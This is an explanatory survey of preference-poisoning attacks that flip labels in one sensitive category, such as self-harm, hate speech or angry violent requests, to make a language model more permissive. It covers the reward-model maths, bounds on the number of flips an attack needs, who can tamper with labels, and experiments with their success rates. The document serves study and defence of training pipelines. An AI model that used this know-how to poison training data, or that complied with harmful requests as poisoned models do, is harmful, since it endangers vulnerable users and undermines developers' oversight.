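# Poisoned preference labels that make a language model more permissive in specific sensitive categories

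## Preference labels, refusals and who can alter the labels

Preference tuning is a training stage in which a language model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Developers use it to shape tone and helpfulness, and to teach refusal. A chatbot declines certain requests partly because somebody marked a refusal as the better answer to similar requests. Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this data. An attacker can limit the corruption to one sensitive category, such as self-harm or hate speech, in which a model should refuse some requests or answer them with care. The resulting model may answer harmful requests in that category more readily and behave much as before elsewhere.

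A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, a user might ask how to read a former partner's messages without the partner noticing. One answer declines, explains that this would be a form of stalking, and offers to talk about the break-up, while the other gives working instructions. Training makes the kind of answer that the annotator marks as chosen more likely, both for this prompt and for others like it. The training code has no other information about which answer is better. A label flip swaps the two marks without changing the text, so if the refusal was originally marked as chosen, the flip makes the model more likely to give instructions instead.

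### From a label to a tuned model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four stages.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A model that has only been pre-trained on large amounts of text is bad at conversation, so developers train it on examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes these as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". The examples can include refusals. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 24,500 examples for this stage, of which 4,500 were refusals.

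The next step is to collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Both research groups ran their experiments on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, a single annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. A hostile annotator would therefore control the prompt and the ranking, but not the wording of the answers.

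Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. From then on, the reward model replaces the annotators, because people could not rate every answer produced in the last stage. It only roughly reproduces human choices. Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on clean labels, matched the human choice on 73% of test pairs, which they considered a strong result for this dataset.

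In the last stage the policy, the language model that will eventually answer users, writes answers to prompts and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift towards any strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The policy maximises the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

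r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's spread of answers to x has moved from the reference model's. The number β sets the price of moving. When β is large the policy stays close to where it began, whatever the scores. When β is small it follows the scores much further. The penalty restrains movement in every direction, so it slows the learning of good refusals as well as the unlearning of them.

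Under PPO, a flipped label affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. The reward model does all the rating in the last stage, so the annotator who flipped the label has no direct influence there. Rando and Tramèr gave this as a reason to expect RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter route and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. For each pair it maximises

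log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first ratio is above 1 if the policy has become more likely than the reference model to give the chosen answer, and the second is the same comparison for the rejected answer. Training raises the first ratio relative to the second. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero. Swapping y⁺ and y⁻ at this step reverses the gradient without changing its size, so a flipped pair cancels a correctly labelled copy of the same pair.

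In commercial pipelines, preference labels are one influence among several. OpenAI's post-mortem lists several reward signals that the company weighs against each other, including correctness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. An experiment in which a single preference dataset is the only reward signal therefore probably overstates what the same number of flipped labels would do to a large commercial model.

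### Counting the altered labels

Two percentages describe the size of an attack. The poisoning rate is the number of altered pairs as a share of the whole preference dataset. The category flip rate is the same number as a share of the pairs in the targeted category.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 2,000, or 2%, concern self-harm. An attacker who flips the labels on half of those pairs alters 1,000 labels, so the category flip rate is 50% and the poisoning rate is 1%. Flipping every self-harm pair would raise the poisoning rate to only 2%. If the attacker instead flipped 1,000 labels at random across the whole dataset, the poisoning rate would still be 1%, but only about 20 of the flips would land on self-harm pairs, leaving 99% of the labels in that category unchanged. When half the self-harm labels are flipped, as many point one way as the other, and if the attacker picked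 the pairs at random, the labels provide no net signal about whether to refuse.

Published percentages are easy to misread because their denominators differ. Rando and Tramèr trained their reward models on the harmlessness data alone, so their 0.5% (212 conversations) would be a smaller share of a dataset that also covered helpfulness. Sanderson and colleagues counted poisoned examples in the supervised stage as a share of the refusals. Their 2% comes to 90 examples, which is less than 0.4% of all the training data at that stage. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, cite evidence that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion. If so, a larger dataset offers less protection than one would expect from the lower percentage.

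These rates describe the data. The measure for the model is its compliance rate, the share of requests in one category that it should refuse but answers. A permissive shift is a rise in that rate compared with a model trained on unaltered labels. The comparison matters because honest labels can also favour compliance, so a model trained on them may be lenient without any tampering. For example, the open dataset UltraFeedback scored answers on four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, and a widely used version reduces these scores to one verdict per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, that verdict has to favour one over the other.

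### Triggers, categories and injected pairs

Much of the research on preference poisoning concerns triggers, which are words, phrases or styles in the prompt that switch on behaviour planted by the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr studied label flips tied to a secret word. The attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests on any subject when the prompt contains the word and to refuse as usual otherwise. Only people who know the word can use it, and a safety test that does not include it will not detect the attack.

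Label flips tied to a category need no secret trigger, because the subject of the request brings out the changed behaviour. Entezami and Naseh (2025) examined this kind of flip in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, with hate speech as the target, and contrasted it with earlier work that had used triggers or picked pairs at random. The changed behaviour affects every user who asks about the subject, including people in distress who have never heard of data poisoning. Anyone who asks the model enough questions on the subject and knows how it should respond can also discover the change.

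Injection adds new pairs containing text the attacker supplies and leaves the existing labels unchanged. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) is an example. According to Entezami and Naseh, its attack taught the reward model to overrate texts containing certain keywords, so that the tuned model wrote about those keywords with the sentiment the attacker wanted. Reviewers can read injected text and filters can scan it, whereas a label flip adds no new text to the dataset.

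The literature's terms do not distinguish between these. Sanderson and colleagues use "label-flipping" for attacks that all involve a trigger, and they extend the term to supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker changes the text by replacing a refusal with a harmful completion. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) more carefully separates injection from flipping, and both from random noise caused by annotators' mistakes or lack of expertise. It also cites a proof that injection may need a large poisoned set to mislead training on a fixed dataset, and later work in which a small, well-chosen set of flips was enough.

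Results for one kind of poisoning can't be assumed to hold for another. A rare trigger word appears in the poisoned pairs and almost nowhere else, so the honest pairs contain almost nothing that contradicts what the model learns about it. Untriggered flips in a category compete with honest pairs on the same subject, so the attacker would probably need to flip a larger share of the relevant pairs. The low poisoning rates reported for trigger attacks are therefore a poor guide to how many flips it would take to make a model more permissive in one category.

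### Who is in a position to alter them

Annotators are the most obvious people who could alter the labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues note in *RLHFPoison* that RLHF relies on people to rank text, which lets a hostile annotator rank malicious text higher. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, and that Anthropic had confirmed using human review to improve its models as well. One person among hundreds supplies a small part of the labels. But if the work is divided by subject or expertise, the same person could supply a large part of the labels in one category, and the relevant flip rate would then be the one for that category.

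A labelling company often sits between the annotators and the developer. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its customers. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach connected to malicious code that hackers had planted in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that the intruders might have reached customers' datasets. The article mentions stolen data and attempted extortion, but no sign that anyone changed a label. Read access is enough to steal a dataset, but an attacker who wants to flip labels must be able to change the dataset and have the altered version used in training. Still, the breach shows that outsiders can get inside a company that supplies several leading developers.

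Tuning software can also alter the labels. Many organisations tune models with other people's tools; Entezami and Naseh note that one open-source library, TRL, had passed 8 million downloads. They showed in an experiment that a malicious platform could flip labels after the customer had handed over a clean dataset, so inspecting the customer's own copy would not reveal the change.

Publishers of open datasets can affect everyone who downloads their files. An accidental labelling error in UltraFeedback, for example, was also present in the preference data for Zephyr, a well-known open chatbot. Argilla, which makes a tool for labelling and inspecting data, noticed that some answers with the highest possible score of 10 had highly negative written critiques. Its staff traced the problem to roughly 2,000 examples. People found the error by sorting the examples by score and reading some of them.

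Users also supply preference labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) names the lack of quality control as the critical limitation of such feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user gives positive feedback to answers that had bypassed the model's safety training. Hillel and colleagues tested how much a single ordinary user could deliberately change a model through prompts and votes alone. In two models with 7 billion parameters, a few hundred interactions were enough to plant false facts and insecure coding habits, with hardly any change on standard benchmarks. They did not try to weaken refusals, so their result leaves open how well the method would make a model more permissive.

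AI systems now also do some of this work. Anthropic says existing Claude models generate training data for later ones, and it considers deliberate sabotage by such a model a risk worth assessing.

### How well anyone can police the labels

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) gives a rare view of quality control at this scale. It draws on interviews with three contractors working for OpenAI and on internal documents, one of which listed more than ten thousand workers on some projects. The rules forbade contractors to use AI for their judgements. Two of the three said that people had been fired for doing so, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught".

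Contractors' use of chatbots to do their rating illustrates how hard it is to know where a label came from, although it is cheating rather than poisoning, and nobody has shown that it made any model more permissive. An internal document told the contractors who review other contractors' work to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. These reviewers looked for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two clues are available only when the contractor has written something. A bare choice between two answers gives reviewers much less evidence, and a careful saboteur could take a normal amount of time to make it.

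The same article contains the closest thing to a confession of this kind of poisoning. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose at random or purposely picked the worst output to sabotage training, and added, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes". This is a single anonymous account with no details about which model was affected or whether any subject was targeted. Random choices spread over many topics would also act more like noise than like a deliberate attempt to reduce refusals in one category.

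Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate preference-poisoning attack on a deployed model. This offers limited reassurance, because developers rarely publish their preference data and an outsider would have trouble telling a poisoned model from a badly tuned one. An unintended shift did reach the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, together with other changes, by weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had performed well in offline evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, after the change in behaviour became obvious in ordinary use.

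## How flipped labels in one category change the reward model

When developers tune a model with PPO, flipped labels first change the reward model's scores. The size of the change depends on how many honest labels in the category contradict the flipped ones. Whether the change stays within the category depends on which features the reward model uses to tell harmful answers from safe ones, and on what other pairs it trains on.

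### Fitting scores to comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula dates from 1952 and assumes that each answer has a hidden score. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, it reads

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time.

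Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the following loss, added up over all preference pairs:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer y⁺ scores far above the rejected answer y⁻, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap when y⁺ scores far below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

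The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that the best policy also stays the same under such shifts. The score of a harmful answer therefore means little by itself. A poisoned reward model could give that answer the same score as a clean model does and still rank it above the safe answer, by scoring the safe answer lower. A more useful measure is the reward margin, which is the score of the safe answer minus the score of the harmful one.

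### How the margin falls

Suppose that annotators prefer the safe answer 75% of the time in one category, and that the reward model gives every pair in the category the same margin m. The average loss is then

−0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m)

and its slope is σ(m) − 0.75. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at m = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The 25% of labels that favour the harmful answer keep the margin finite. If annotators were unanimous, the loss would go on falling as the margin grew without limit.

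An attacker flips a share f of the category's labels, chosen at random. The share of labels that favour the safe answer becomes 0.75(1 − f) + 0.25f, and the fitted margin is the logarithm of the new odds. The table also gives the margins for a category in which annotators favoured the safe answer 95% of the time before the attack.

| Category flip rate | Labels favouring the safe answer (originally 75%) | Margin (originally 75%) | Margin (originally 95%) |
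|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 1.82 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 37.5% | −0.51 | −0.97 |
| 100% | 25% | −1.10 | −2.94 |

Flipping labels weakens the reward model's preference for the safe answer before reversing it. At a flip rate of 25%, the safe answer still scores higher, but the margin has shrunk by more than half, so the policy is tuned against a weaker signal. The first flips reduce the margin more where annotators agree more. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers it by 1.13 in the category with 95% agreement and by only 0.25 in the category with 75% agreement.

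Under the formula, the margin in the 75% category halves at a flip rate of about 23%. This is roughly consistent with the results in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), where labels were flipped at random throughout a public dataset. The average margin halved at a flip rate of about 16% in a reward model with 86 million parameters and about 33% in one with 2 billion.

Defenders shouldn't treat a 50% flip rate as a safety threshold, because that figure assumes the flips are random, so that some of them turn labels for the harmful answer into labels for the safe one. If every flipped label had originally favoured the safe answer, a flip rate of 25% would bring the margin in the 75% category to zero.

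### What one flip does to training

Actual reward models don't store a margin for each category. They compute scores from features of the text, and the simplest version is linear:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and the answer, and w is a list of weights. Large reward models have this form in their last layer. A language model turns the text into a few thousand numbers, and a linear layer turns those into a score.

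Training changes the weights in small steps that follow the gradient, a vector recording how the loss responds to each weight. For one pair, let d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected answer, and let m = w · d be the difference between their scores. The pair contributes −σ(−m) d to the gradient. After a flip, it contributes +σ(m) d instead. Subtracting one from the other gives

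σ(m) d + σ(−m) d = d

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. The weights have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every point in training.

For example, suppose the current weights give the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning. The correct label pushes the weights toward that answer with a strength of 0.1, because they already strongly favour it, while the flipped label pushes them away with a strength of 0.9. If the chance is 50%, both strengths are 0.5. In both cases, flipping the label changes the push by a total of 1.

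Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this identity for DPO with log-linear policies, which compute an answer's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, the shift is β times the feature difference. They derive the version for linear reward models in an appendix.

The effects of several flips on the gradient add up. Pairs on the same subject that compare a refusal with a harmful answer probably have similar feature differences. If so, flips within one category mostly reinforce each other.

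### When other categories move too

A reward model with two features is enough to show how flips in one category can affect another. The general feature is 1 for any harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The category feature is 1 only for harmful answers about self-harm. The reward is

r = −a · (harmful) − b · (harmful and about self-harm)

so the margin is a + b for self-harm and a for every other category. Before the attack, a is 1.10 and b is 0. The attacker then flips every self-harm label, and the best fit for that category becomes a + b = −1.10.

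If the training data also contain plenty of honestly labeled pairs from other categories, those pairs keep a at 1.10. The flipped labels then change only the category weight b, which falls to −2.20. As a result, the reward model prefers harmful answers about self-harm, but its preferences on hate speech, fraud and all other topics don't change.

The outcome is different if a developer trains the finished reward model further on the self-harm pairs alone. The two features always occur together in these pairs, so training changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum has to fall by 2.20, which leaves a at 0 and b at −1.10. The model no longer distinguishes safe from harmful answers in the other categories, even though none of their labels were flipped. The spillover is worse if the general feature has larger values than the category feature. If its values are twice as large, the general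 feature accounts for four-fifths of the change in the score, because its weight moves twice as fast and each step counts double. The margin in the other categories then drops to −0.66.

A reward model might also have no feature that picks out the category, in which case the effect of the flips spreads across all harmful answers. If self-harm makes up 2% of the pairs, flipping all of them lowers the margin only from 1.10 to 1.05 everywhere, so the attack fails. If it makes up 20%, the margin falls to 0.62 everywhere. Many training methods penalize large weights, which gives results between those with and without a category feature. The penalty discourages a category weight as large as −2.20, so the general weight absorbs part of the change.

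Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that reversing labels in one field strongly affected reward models' preferences in other fields. They took two openly available reward models with 8 billion parameters and trained each further on 1,000 pairs from either medical or financial advice, with the labels reversed so that plausible but harmful advice was the chosen answer. They then tested each model on pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model. Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher. It did so on 86% of pairs from the seven other fields after the medical training and on 97% after the financial training, while its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points. The medical training reversed its preference on every pair about home safety but on only 55% of pairs about relationships.

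The training data contained no correctly labeled pairs from other fields, so the experiment resembles further training on self-harm pairs alone. It probably overstates how far the effects of the same flips would spread if they were part of a large mixed dataset.

A smaller margin is not proof of poisoning, because narrow training seems to shrink margins whatever the labels are. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled as preferred. The model's average margin between sound and harmful advice fell from 37 to 3, but it still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs.

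The reversal also had limits. With open-ended questions outside the advice format, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. On the safety part of the benchmark, its accuracy fell but its preferences did not reverse. Puri and Prakash infer that the models had learned something narrower than harmfulness in general. The shared feature may have been something like confident bad advice. If so, the effect of the flips would spread more readily to other kinds of bad advice than to requests for weapons. A developer's list of categories is therefore an unreliable guide to where the effect will spread.

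Honest pairs from other categories can limit the spillover, but they don't repair the targeted category. In the two-feature example, they restore a to 1.10 and push b down to −2.20, but the self-harm margin stays at −1.10. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) use a similar regression model to explain why clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, because the classifier could no longer predict the false label from the shapes of the digits and had to rely on the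 patch.

A subject can work like the patch. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip. When the question was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Both experiments used supervised training, so they support the mechanism but don't measure its effect in reward models.

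The kind of clean data the developer adds also matters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on research-related data made four models behave worse in a privacy-sensitive domain. Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. Under the two-feature model, behavior should improve steadily as clean data are added, but it did not. This may be because the safety examples differed from the training data in too many ways to isolate the feature that mattered.

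### Lower bounds on the number of flips

Because the shifts add up, Yang and colleagues could calculate a minimum number of flips for a given target. Training ends where the gradient is zero. At the policy the attacker wants, the clean data produce some other gradient, g†, and the flips have to cancel it. The feature vectors in their model have a length of at most 1, so the difference between two of them has a length of at most 2. A single flip can then shift the DPO gradient by no more than 2β, which gives

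number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. If the attacker accepts a policy close to the target, at which a gradient of length ε remains, the numerator becomes ‖g†‖ − ε.

The bound assumes a log-linear policy with fixed features and an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. It also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of a loss that penalizes moving away from the reference model's parameters, a penalty that makes the minimum unique. Some set of flips must also be able to reach the target, and for many targets there may be none. The bound is a necessary condition, so an attacker with enough flips to meet it could still fail.

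The lower bound can also be loose. For example, with 100 pairs from the 75% category and a single feature that is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for safe ones, an attacker has to cancel a gradient of length 25 to bring the margin to zero. For a linear reward model, β drops out of the formula and the bound is 12.5, which rounds up to 13 flips. The true minimum is 25, because 25 flips turn a 75–25 split in favour of the safe answer into an even one.

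Yang and colleagues also give conditions that rule out any successful attack with K flips. One of them uses the fact that shifts in different directions partly cancel. If no shift is longer than B, and the cosine similarity between any two of them is at most μ, then K flips can produce a combined shift no longer than

B √( K + μK(K − 1) )

A hundred flips add up to a length of 10B if they are at right angles to one another, and 100B if they all point in the same direction. Flips within one category probably point in similar directions, so this condition is least reassuring for attacks that target a single category. μ is the largest similarity anywhere in the dataset, so two near-duplicate pairs are enough to bring it close to 1.

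For linear reward models with fixed features, Kusaka and colleagues derived bounds from a different observation. The labels affect the fitted weights only through a sum of feature differences, and this sum has one component per feature. With about 4,000 features and 160,000 pairs, a huge number of label patterns lead to the same reward model, and some of them need far fewer changes than others. To find the lower bound, one takes the intended change in the label of each pair and keeps only the part, δ, that the features can register. The bound is then

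‖δ‖² / max |δᵢ|

In the example with 100 pairs, every δᵢ is 0.25 in size, so the bound gives 6.25 / 0.25 = 25 flips, which is the true minimum. Kusaka and colleagues also show that with extra features, a given target takes more flips to reach, because fewer label patterns are equivalent.

An extended version of the paper (2025) tested how much this redundancy matters in practice. It started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and looked for a pattern with fewer flips and the same effect. Across three language models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, the new attack needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and 8% to 13% fewer on one of 73,907. On the larger dataset, it also lengthened the answers less. There was no reduction in flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training pairs. The number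 of flips in a published attack is thus an unreliable guide to the minimum needed, especially for large datasets.

### How injection compares

An injected pair has less effect than a flipped label, because a flip removes a label from one side and adds one to the other, while an injected pair only adds one. In the example with 100 pairs, an attacker can bring the margin to zero by flipping 25 labels, which leaves 50 on each side, or by adding 50 new pairs that favour the harmful answer, which makes 75 on each side.

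Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied how many injected pairs it takes to impose a target policy, both for RLHF with a linear reward model and for DPO with a log-linear policy. Their upper bounds grow roughly in proportion to the number of clean pairs. These bounds show how many pairs are sufficient, but fewer might also work, so the theorems don't establish Yang and colleagues' claim that the attacker needs a number of pairs that scales with the dataset.

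Nika and colleagues prove only one lower bound for an attack on an existing dataset, and it applies to DPO. The bound subtracts the number of clean pairs, because those pairs may already support the attacker's target. For a large dataset, it therefore falls below zero and guarantees nothing. They also assume an unusually powerful attacker, who can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

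### What a defender can take from the bounds

Only lower bounds offer any assurance, and each applies to a single target policy. An attacker who wants a permissive shift would accept any policy that answers more of the category's harmful requests, so a defender would have to calculate the bound for every unacceptable policy and rely on the smallest. That bound could be low, because a policy that differs from the clean one in a single small category may be close to it overall, and Yang and colleagues note that targets close to the clean policy generally have a smaller g† to cancel.

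The analysis by Kusaka and colleagues is more useful for judging the risk from a particular supplier of labels. If an untrusted annotator controls k labels, the developer must consider every reward model that any equivalent pattern of k changes could produce. When pairs far outnumber features, this set is much larger than the set from the obvious changes alone.

These numbers don't carry over directly to a large network. Yang and colleagues show that a version of their identity still holds for neural networks, but the shift a flip causes depends on the current weights. The same flip can have a strong effect early in training and a different one later, so there is no fixed set of vectors to add up. The loss can also have many minima, and the starting point and the optimiser determine which one training reaches. When Kusaka and colleagues let the features change during training, the fitted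 reward model was no longer unique. The number of flips needed became very small in the worst case, though they consider this result too pessimistic for practice. In RLHF, limiting how much the reward model changes also doesn't by itself limit how much the policy changes.

The order of training also matters. These bounds all assume that the clean and altered pairs enter the loss together, so that every clean label helps offset the flipped ones. The reward models that Puri and Prakash used had already been trained on 26 million curated pairs. Further training on 1,000 reversed pairs was enough to overturn their preferences, because the earlier pairs were no longer in the training data to offset the reversed ones.

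## Experiments that targeted one topic or one kind of request

The bounds in the previous section hold for simple models with fixed features. Researchers have to train a large neural network on flipped labels to find out how the labels affect it, and very few have done so for a single category without a trigger. Entezami and Naseh's experiment on hate speech is the closest. Rando and Tramèr limited one version of their attack to prompts about murder, but they still used a secret word as the trigger. Some later studies instead used triggers that occur in ordinary conversation, such as an angry tone or a particular subject.

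### Flipping the labels on hate speech

In Entezami and Naseh's scenario, the customer of a malicious tuning platform wants to reduce hate speech. They assembled 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset. An automatic classifier had flagged 1,548 of these as containing hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, and they drew the other 4,644 at random. They flipped the labels on between a quarter and all of the flagged pairs, and trained two small reward models on each version of the data. One was built on DistilBERT and the other on GPT-2, both language models from 2019. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the original human choice on Anthropic's test pairs, which cover many subjects.

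| Category flip rate | Flipped pairs | Poisoning rate | Accuracy (DistilBERT) | Accuracy (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

The poisoning rates are high because hate speech made up a quarter of the dataset by design. When a quarter of all pairs favour the worse answer, a reward model may learn something about harmful answers in general, not only about hate speech.

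The accuracies aren't enough to tell whether that happened. If a quarter of the test pairs concerned hate speech and the flips exactly reversed the model's choices on them, accuracy on those pairs would fall from about 66% to 34%, and overall accuracy would fall by about 8 points. The actual drops were 6.7 points for DistilBERT and 3.3 for GPT-2. A partial reversal on hate speech could explain them, but so could a small loss of accuracy on every subject, and Entezami and Naseh did not report accuracy on hate speech separately. The GPT-2 model also did slightly better at a flip rate of 50% than at 25%, so differences of half a point are probably noise.

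Entezami and Naseh used clean and poisoned reward models to score 1,284 texts related to hate speech. Of these, 344 came from Anthropic's test data and 940 from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for testing hate speech detectors. The poisoned models generally gave the texts higher scores than the clean ones did. Entezami and Naseh inferred that the poisoned models were more likely to encourage hate speech.

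That inference is weaker than it looks, because reward scores have no fixed zero and the models were trained separately. The poisoned models may have given higher scores to everything, including polite refusals. Reward margins would have been much better evidence. Even scoring some harmless text with both models would have helped show whether the rise was specific to hate speech.

Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to tune three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million, 345 million and 762 million parameters. They used PPO and about 30,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them from a collection of toxic text openings. The clean reward model then scored each policy's responses to the same evaluation prompts. This evidence is stronger than that from the previous part of the experiment because any arbitrary constant in the scores is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the comparison. The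 policies tuned with poisoned reward models tended to score lower, and the change was already noticeable at a category flip rate of 25%. Swapping DistilBERT for GPT-2 as the reward model gave similar results.

A lower score is hard to interpret, because a policy could lose points by writing more hateful text or by writing worse text, and the judge agreed with people on only about two-thirds of test pairs. In the largest policy, flipping all the hate speech labels moved the scores towards zero, which Entezami and Naseh described as a drop in quality. Nobody read the answers and counted the hateful ones. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a large human evaluation would be more reliable and that larger models may behave differently.

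GPT-2 is also a text-completion model, not a chat assistant. It wasn't trained to refuse requests, so the experiment has no compliance rate to compare. All the evaluation prompts related to hate speech, so the results don't show whether the policies changed on other subjects. The experiment didn't compare these flips with an equal number of random ones. It shows that flips in one category can pass through a reward model and change what a small policy writes, but not that a model trained to refuse would become more permissive in that category alone.

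### Violent requests made in anger

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models that had learned to refuse. They targeted violent requests that also contain an angry remark, because an angry person who is asking how to hurt somebody may act on the answer. Every poisoned pair contained both elements, with the labels flipped to favour the harmful answer. Anger therefore works as a trigger that users can set off without knowing it exists.

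The experiments used six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Either 1% or 10% of the preference data was poisoned. The dataset has roughly 42,000 pairs, and a classifier identified 8,578 of the prompts as violent, so poisoning 1% of the data corresponds to about 5% of the violent prompts, and poisoning 10% to about half. The supervised stage also used the poisoned data, so some of the effect may come from training directly on the harmful answers rather than from the preference labels.

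Dutta and colleagues defined three measures, each of them the share of answers that GPT-4.1 judged harmful on a set of 200 prompts:

- The attack success rate uses violent requests with phrases that appeared in the poisoned data.
- The generalised attack success rate uses violent requests with angry phrases that the model had not seen in training.
- The unintended harm rate uses inputs on which the model should behave normally. Of these, 50 are violent requests without an angry phrase, 100 are ordinary requests for help, and 50 are ordinary requests with an angry phrase.

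On a sample of 200 answers, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 98.5% of the time.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested. For comparison, another copy of the model was poisoned with a single secret word instead of the angry phrases.

| Poisoning rate | Phrases in the poisoned data | Attack success | Generalised attack success | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
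| 1% | One secret word | 71.0% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| 1% | Varied angry phrases | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| 10% | One secret word | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| 10% | Varied angry phrases | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

When the training phrases varied, the model answered about as many requests with new angry phrases as with familiar ones, so it had apparently learned to respond to anger in general. Anger about subjects absent from the training phrases also worked, with success rates of 72% and 87% at the two poisoning rates. In conversations of several turns, when a model refused a violent request and the simulated user replied angrily, the model gave a harmful answer within three attempts 75% of the time.

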